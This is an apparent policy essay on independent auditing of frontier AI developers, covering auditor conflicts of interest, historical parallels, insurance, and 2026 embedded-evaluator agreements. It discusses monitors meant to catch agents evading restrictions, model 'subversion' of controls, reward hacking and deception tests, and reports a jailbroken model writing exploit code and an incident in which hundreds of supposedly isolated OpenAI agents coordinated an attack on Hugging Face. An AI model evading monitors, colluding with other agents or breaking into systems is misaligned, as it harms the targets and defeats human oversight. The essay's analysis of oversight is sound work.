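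The Tech Portal reports that the jailbroken model had written code in one case that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic worked with the department and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a fix. The resulting program blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests, according to Anthropic, and passes blocked requests to an older model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

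The order had the practical effect of a licence, since Anthropic changed its product and got the department's approval before selling it again. But it did not amount to a licensing system, because the department used a licensing board's power to suspend without the application and published standard that would normally come first.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as accepting that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order fell furthest short on transparency. Just Security warns that one-off private orders may be the only tool the department has unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

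## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the developer-pays model, an AI developer chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A developer that dislikes its auditor can usually hire another. Drug companies also pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, but they cannot replace the agency if they dislike its verdict. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, keeps the developer-pays model, as would the Illinois bill and the draft federal act. The model makes even an honest auditor less credible, because a reader of a favourable report cannot easily tell whether the auditor found nothing wrong or wanted the next contract.

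### A small model of the conflict

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in an AI model and cares only about money. If it issues a false clean report, there is a chance, e, that somebody exposes it, at a cost, R, in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If it reports the fault, there is an added chance, s, that the developer drops it, and it then loses future fees worth V. The auditor tells the truth when:

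e × R > s × V

These figures are invented for illustration. If future fees are worth $10 million and an adverse report raises the chance of losing them by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $4 million on average. If exposure would cost $30 million but has only a 5 per cent chance, lying costs $1.5 million on average. The auditor therefore clears the model, and would keep doing so until the chance of exposure rose above about 13 per cent.

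| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Expected cost of lying (e × R) | Expected cost of honesty (s × V) | Auditor's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 5% × $30m = $1.5m | 40% × $10m = $4m | False |
| Pooled fees, but developer still chooses | 5% × $30m = $1.5m | 40% × $10m = $4m | False |
| Random assignment | 5% × $30m = $1.5m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | True |
| Re-inspection of one report in five | 24% × $30m = $7.2m | 40% × $10m = $4m | True |
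| Re-inspection with a milder penalty | 24% × $10m = $2.4m | 40% × $10m = $4m | False |

Random assignment reduces s because the developer can no longer drop the auditor, though it might still complain to whoever runs the lottery. Re-inspection raises e, but it does little good if an auditor caught lying faces only a small penalty. Pooled fees stop the developer from withholding payment or offering extra for a favorable report, but they don't change the result on their own, because the auditor still wants the developer to pick it next time.

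### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator.

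Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

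The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

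Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by 29 percentage points.

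The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution when the factory was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, at least, changing auditors' incentives was enough to change most of the reports. That is an encouraging answer to Max Bazerman and other psychologists, who have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

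About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, apparently because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was small. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. If the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

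The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor that faces re-inspection can still profit from a reputation for leniency.

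Duflo and her colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. The regulator later required random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

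### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

Random assignment worked in Gujarat in a market with hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations, and most of them probably could not test a frontier model for every serious danger. If four auditors were qualified to examine five developers, each auditor would expect to be assigned the same developer again within a few years, and its staff might hope to work for that developer. Random assignment would still reduce the auditor's fear of losing a client, but by less than it did in Gujarat.

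The lottery also depends on any auditor being able to start quickly. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, as a financial auditor does. An AI auditor would probably need at least two years to make learning a developer's internal systems worthwhile, which is also long enough to form friendships there that could compromise the auditor's independence.

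In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment as the auditors and took samples at the same outlets, so a large gap between their readings was strong evidence that an auditor was wrong. Two competent AI evaluators may disagree because they gave the model different tools or wrote different prompts. A dishonest auditor could defend a soft report as a difference in method, and nobody could fairly pay auditors for accuracy without first agreeing on the correct answer. But a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If auditors had to record their tests, a second team could repeat them on the same copy, so re-inspection might work better for that part of an audit than it did in Gujarat.

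A small market may also have an advantage, because an auditor with a famous name has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and her colleagues acknowledge this, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough even when a few firms dominate a market.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron, a Houston energy company, paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. A few weeks later, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, from advising on Enron's books. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

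That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over about four years. It filed for bankruptcy in December. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had collapsed.

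Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, conclude from this that financial dependence undermines oversight. But Andersen as a whole barely depended on Enron, which supplied less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The Houston partners who ran the account depended on it heavily, and they had the most influence over the audit. The relevant values of V and R are therefore those for the people who write the report. Losing an AI developer as a client could matter little to a large consulting firm but do serious harm to the partner who won the contract.

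Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and put independent directors in charge of hiring them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from a levy on public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. In the model, the Act lowered V and raised e, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

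Audit quality seems to have improved, though it is hard to say by how much. In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and some in countries that kept them out. Auditors that faced inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

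The board's own inspections, however, found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The board looks for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer.

Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, another large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some came from a board employee who wanted a job at KPMG. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams. Staff at an AI re-inspector would face the same temptation if they hoped to work for the auditors.

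### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but from the early 1970s the largest agencies charged the companies that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank packaging mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only for the ratings it used. Moody's income from rating complex products like these rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. The commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

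Poor models explain some of this, since few agencies expected house prices to fall nationwide. But several studies suggest that the payment arrangement also contributed. Duflo and colleagues cite Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by issuers. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite John Griffin and Dragon Tang's study of complex debt products, which found that an agency's internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients.

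Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, its older competitors, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave more favourable ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting default. This finding raises doubts about Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which rely on competition between private regulators to improve their methods. Such competition will improve safety only if customers want strict regulation or the government can recognise when a regulator is lax.

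A developer that shops for a favourable audit can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. If a system has a dangerous fault and each auditor independently has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, a developer that tries three auditors and publishes the best report has a 66 per cent chance of getting a clean one. With five auditors, the chance is 83 per cent. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. Making developers disclose every assessment they commission, including those they abandon, would be a simple precaution.

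Later reforms left the payment model for credit ratings mostly intact. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the main agencies to charge in advance, so issuers could no longer get free preliminary opinions. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some complex securities. Congress instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the rating agencies' mistakes.

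### Money and access in AI evaluation

AI developers can withhold access as well as fees from evaluators, which explains why evaluators have admitted to the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they are cautious. An organisation that tests unreleased models cannot do its work if no developer will show it one. An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on developers for this access.

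The nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, goes further than most to protect its independence. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing from developers. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes an unusually close version of that work. This access gives METR better evidence, but it also means METR would lose more if its relationship with Anthropic soured.

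Philanthropy pays for most of this. In October 2024 RAND (2024) announced that it and METR would share about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors, to develop tests for frontier models. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

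Losing a developer's goodwill would no longer threaten METR financially. But some of its donors presumably give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a sceptic could suspect METR of exaggerating danger, just as a critic of the industry suspects an auditor paid by developers of playing it down. Having many donors with different interests helps, and so does publishing their names. METR's supporters include charitable foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

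An auditor can have personal ties to AI companies, whoever pays it. METR disclosed in one report that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Koivula and Tlaie add that an assessor may still hold shares in a former employer, or later take a job at a company they have assessed.

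A strict ban on ties between evaluators and AI companies would leave few people to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies. A reasonable rule would bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess or having recently worked there, and require them to disclose friendships. Disclosure is a weak remedy, but it lets readers decide how much to trust a report.

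Anthropic has taken a different approach with the consulting firm Accenture, announcing in September 2026 that staff from Faculty, an AI business within Accenture, would work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Anthropic is paying for this directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. An accounting firm that audited a public company while promoting its products would risk breaking American independence rules. No such rules cover AI evaluators, so Anthropic and Accenture would do well to explain how they keep the two contracts separate.

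Other evaluators need to satisfy investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. Investors expect growth, and a company that sells tests to an industry can grow faster if the industry likes it.

The White House accord does not settle any of this. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) points out that it asks for independent assessments without defining independence, saying who is qualified or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could even assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably gain from the accreditation rules she recommends, but her description of the gap is correct.

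Accreditation would make somebody responsible for checking the auditors. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that a "pay-for-play business" will always look biased unless an accreditor oversees it. But accreditors often charge the firms they accredit, which can give them the same conflict of interest. Fathom promotes licensed verification organisations and has its own reasons to favour this kind of solution. Freedman, its chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" reports to keep their customers. A government licence would make getting caught more damaging, but an evaluator chosen by the developer would still be tempted to please it.

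### Pooled funds, assignment and public evaluators

Pooling money to pay for inspections is an old idea. Koivula and Tlaie describe a boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. The owners shared the cost and had a common interest in avoiding explosions.

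AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all. But if three of them supplied most of a voluntary fund, any one could threaten to stop contributing after an unwelcome report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but somebody would still have to decide which evaluators got the money, and the developers should not control that decision.

Government assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, and in Gujarat it worked in combination with other reforms. California's advisers have asked the state to consider it. Its main weakness is that the government may itself be in a dispute with a developer. If the administration that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk had also been choosing auditors, the company could reasonably have feared being assigned a hostile one. A public lottery among qualified evaluators would protect both sides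 better than an official's choice, as long as enough evaluators qualified.

A smaller step would be to use more than one evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If two groups tested the same model and could both publish their findings, each would know that the other might expose a lenient report. Testing twice would use up scarce staff, so it makes most sense for the most dangerous capabilities.

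Public evaluators do not need the developer's fees. They also have a better democratic claim than a private firm, because elected officials can question and replace the evaluators' leaders. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors should not decide whether their own models are safe to release. But it is hard to build a public body good enough to judge. Scale AI says in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that in-house government testing would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. Scale had an obvious interest in saying so, since the government had just chosen it to do some testing. Still, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even with its new money, and a government that pays civil service salaries could find it even harder. A public evaluator also depends on politicians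 for its budget, and they may want the country's developers to succeed.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to developer-paid certification. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would judge the risk with its own money at stake. Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover. A careful developer with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss that large would have expected annual claims of $10 million, and a careless one with a 5 per cent chance would have $50 million. An insurer that mistook the careless developer for the careful one would undercharge it by $40 million a year, while an auditor that made the same mistake might lose nothing.

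A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers can also correct weak incentives to take care. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant protects the neighbours without being paid for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers might pay for research that made all their models safer.

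Trout (2024) proposes a public version. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a government agency a fee for each training run based on the run's risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This measure would be fairly easy to calculate, but if it alone determined the fee, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one for the same run.

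Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay, and losses from frontier AI may be neither. Because disasters are rare, a reckless insurer could undercut its rivals and look successful for years, much as a lax private regulator could. If a disaster cost $100 billion, a $1 billion policy would cover 1 per cent, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the rest. A government could require larger reserves or provide a backstop, but a backstop would give the insurer less reason to be careful. Insurers also care only about harm that leads to a claim, and a model that gradually weakened public debate might never lead to one.

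Many insurers don't want to insure AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, says that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this mainly to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the customers' claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. A legislature that made AI insurance compulsory would therefore also have to give insurers, or testers working for them, a right to inspect developers.

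## What auditors may see and publish

Like insurers and regulators, auditors need to see things that an AI developer would prefer to keep private, but they also have to tell other people what they found. If the developer controls what auditors can see and publish, someone reading a clean report cannot easily tell whether the model is sound, the auditors missed a fault, or they found one and could not write about it.

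### From the claim to the follow-up

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running code. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches at least 99 per cent of its agents' attempts to get round their restrictions, and invites a nonprofit to check the claim.

Auditors need a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "We catch 99 per cent of attempts". "Our agents are under control" is too vague to test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of four claims that the evaluator Apollo Research will test inside the company. One is that strong evaluations do not elicit "subversion", meaning a model's attempt to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The public would learn from a clean report on that claim how the models behaved in tests, but not how they behaved when OpenAI's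 staff used them, so the list has a separate claim about internal use.

The scope of an audit is the set of models, dates and activities it covers. At OpenAI, METR will first study the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. That is a sensible place to look for trouble, but if OpenAI's monitoring failed during a smaller run, METR could accurately report that it found no problems even though the company had a serious one.

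The less access auditors have, the more they must take on trust. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR could test the models itself, but for some information it relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

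Auditors with generous access may have far more evidence than they can read. Suppose the developer in the example has a million transcripts of agents at work, and an agent evaded the monitor in 20 of them. Auditors who read 10,000 transcripts at random have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the developer chooses the 10,000, nobody outside the company can calculate that chance.

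The auditors in this example would probably find no evasion. They could honestly report that result, but they could not honestly conclude that no evasion had occurred. If they also published how many transcripts they read and who chose them, readers could judge how much weight to give the finding.

Developers usually see a draft before publication, which is useful because auditors make mistakes and may not notice that a detail would help attackers. But a developer that must approve a report can also block it. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Blocking unfavourable reports misleads the public much as shopping among auditors does, even if every published report is accurate.

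Redaction can remove the evidence for a finding or the finding itself. If the auditors may report that the monitor missed one attempt in ten but may not show the transcripts, readers have to rely on the auditors' reputation. If the developer removes the finding too, the report may look clean. The damage is smaller if the auditors can say publicly that a redaction affected their conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer. The developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

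The timing of publication also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers often give software companies time to do the same, since publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers. But until the fix is released, people go on using a faulty system without knowing it.

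Finally, somebody has to check whether the developer acted on the report. In March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read an unredacted copy of the version dated 11 February, and it received a revised one on 3 March. It promised to update its review if Anthropic made further changes to the public version that materially affected METR's opinions. Without such follow-up, the public would know that the auditors had asked for changes but not whether the developer had made them.

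### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for such audits. Many of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. They also know the practical difficulties better than most people.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Testing only the product that customers can buy therefore does not qualify, however skilful the tests are. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Where developers do grant more access, they generally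 use individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it, for example if it escapes its restrictions during training or a thief copies it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

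Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company more broadly. At AAL-3, they would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the result.

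In the monitoring example, AAL-1 auditors might attack a copy of the monitor the developer supplied and read the developer's account of how it uses the software. To reach AAL-2, they might also need the log of past incidents, records of who can switch the monitor off, and interviews with the engineers who run it. AAL-4 auditors would have to establish that the developer had no other agents running outside the monitor's coverage. One way might be to account for all the developer's computing power, which would be a huge task.

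In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They wanted frontier developers generally to start at that level and the most advanced ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So even a good audit at that time could not rule out that the developer had misled the auditors about something important.

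The scale is useful because it separates the thoroughness of an audit from its result, so a company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and do badly. Customers may mistake the level for a safety rating, particularly if a developer advertises that it has "achieved AAL-2". Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, reasoning and conclusions along with the level, which would help readers who look beyond the level.

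They also worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, much as Michael Power would predict. One remedy they propose is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards.

### The embedded agreements of 2026

OpenAI has supported outside testing of unreleased models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of the model's autonomy, deception and hacking skills, among other things. Embedded evaluators can also look at how a company trains, tests and uses its models. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme.

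Negotiations over the details were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

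Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The public would therefore learn less from a favourable report by SecureBio than from one by METR, even if the two groups were equally competent and honest.

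OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The agreements differ a good deal. The table compares them with Anthropic's agreement with METR, and a dash means there is no confirmed term on that point.

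| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Systems open to them | Employee interviews | Approval of personnel | Redaction | Right to disclose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six | – | Internal tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | – | Narrow categories only; Anthropic cannot veto findings | Yes; METR can publicly question redactions |
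| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, test results and monitoring systems | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | – | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including refusals to confirm what employees said |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Versions of the model, agent transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | – | – |
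| Transluce at OpenAI | – | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI reviews and approves each person | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Yes, including which requests OpenAI declined |
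| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Internals of models during training | – | – | – | – |

METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than the other evaluators have at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic has also told its staff to treat the METR team much like colleagues, so if METR hears about a problem the agreement doesn't mention, it has a reasonable chance of following it up. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its inspectors, Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily.

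Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a narrower task, in which Apollo will look for subversion during training, tests and internal use, and examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo calls explaining the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers its right to do so an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce, a nonprofit, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

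Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than an assessment meant mainly to inform outsiders.

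### Can OpenAI withhold an unfavourable finding?

Press reports give different impressions of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Mother Jones stressed that OpenAI can withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the same grounds, but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable.

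Under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an unfavorable finding also involves a trade secret, however, OpenAI could have both a permitted and a prohibited reason to request a redaction, and readers would have trouble telling which one it acted on.

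A separate rule covers anything Apollo learns from employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but without independent evidence it can't reveal that the monitor was off.

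The rule has a legitimate purpose, because lunchtime remarks can be wrong and an engineer may not know why a colleague switched something off. But it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that depend on what people say, and those findings are often the hardest to prove any other way.

Transluce has editorial control over its report and can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Its published terms don't include Apollo's promise about unfavourable findings, and they bar it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce discovered that such a model routinely deceived its users, it could not publish that finding, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

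Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This is better than leaving the report with the managers it criticises. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the public cannot question its members about what they read.

### Six days at OpenAI

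In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. California has since sued OpenAI, citing the incident.

The researchers reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to Mother Jones, the researchers initially had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in total.

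The three researchers could not read that much material in six days, and they acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that good methods for overseeing groups of AI agents were lacking.

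AI readers are much better at finding a problem than at showing that there isn't one. In the earlier example of 20 evasions among a million transcripts, AI agents that read every transcript and had a 50 per cent chance of noticing each evasion would almost certainly notice at least one. A person could then read that transcript and confirm it. But this calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent. If they all misunderstood the same trick, they could miss all 20. False alarms are also a problem, because if the agents wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts, people would have to check about 1,000 of them.

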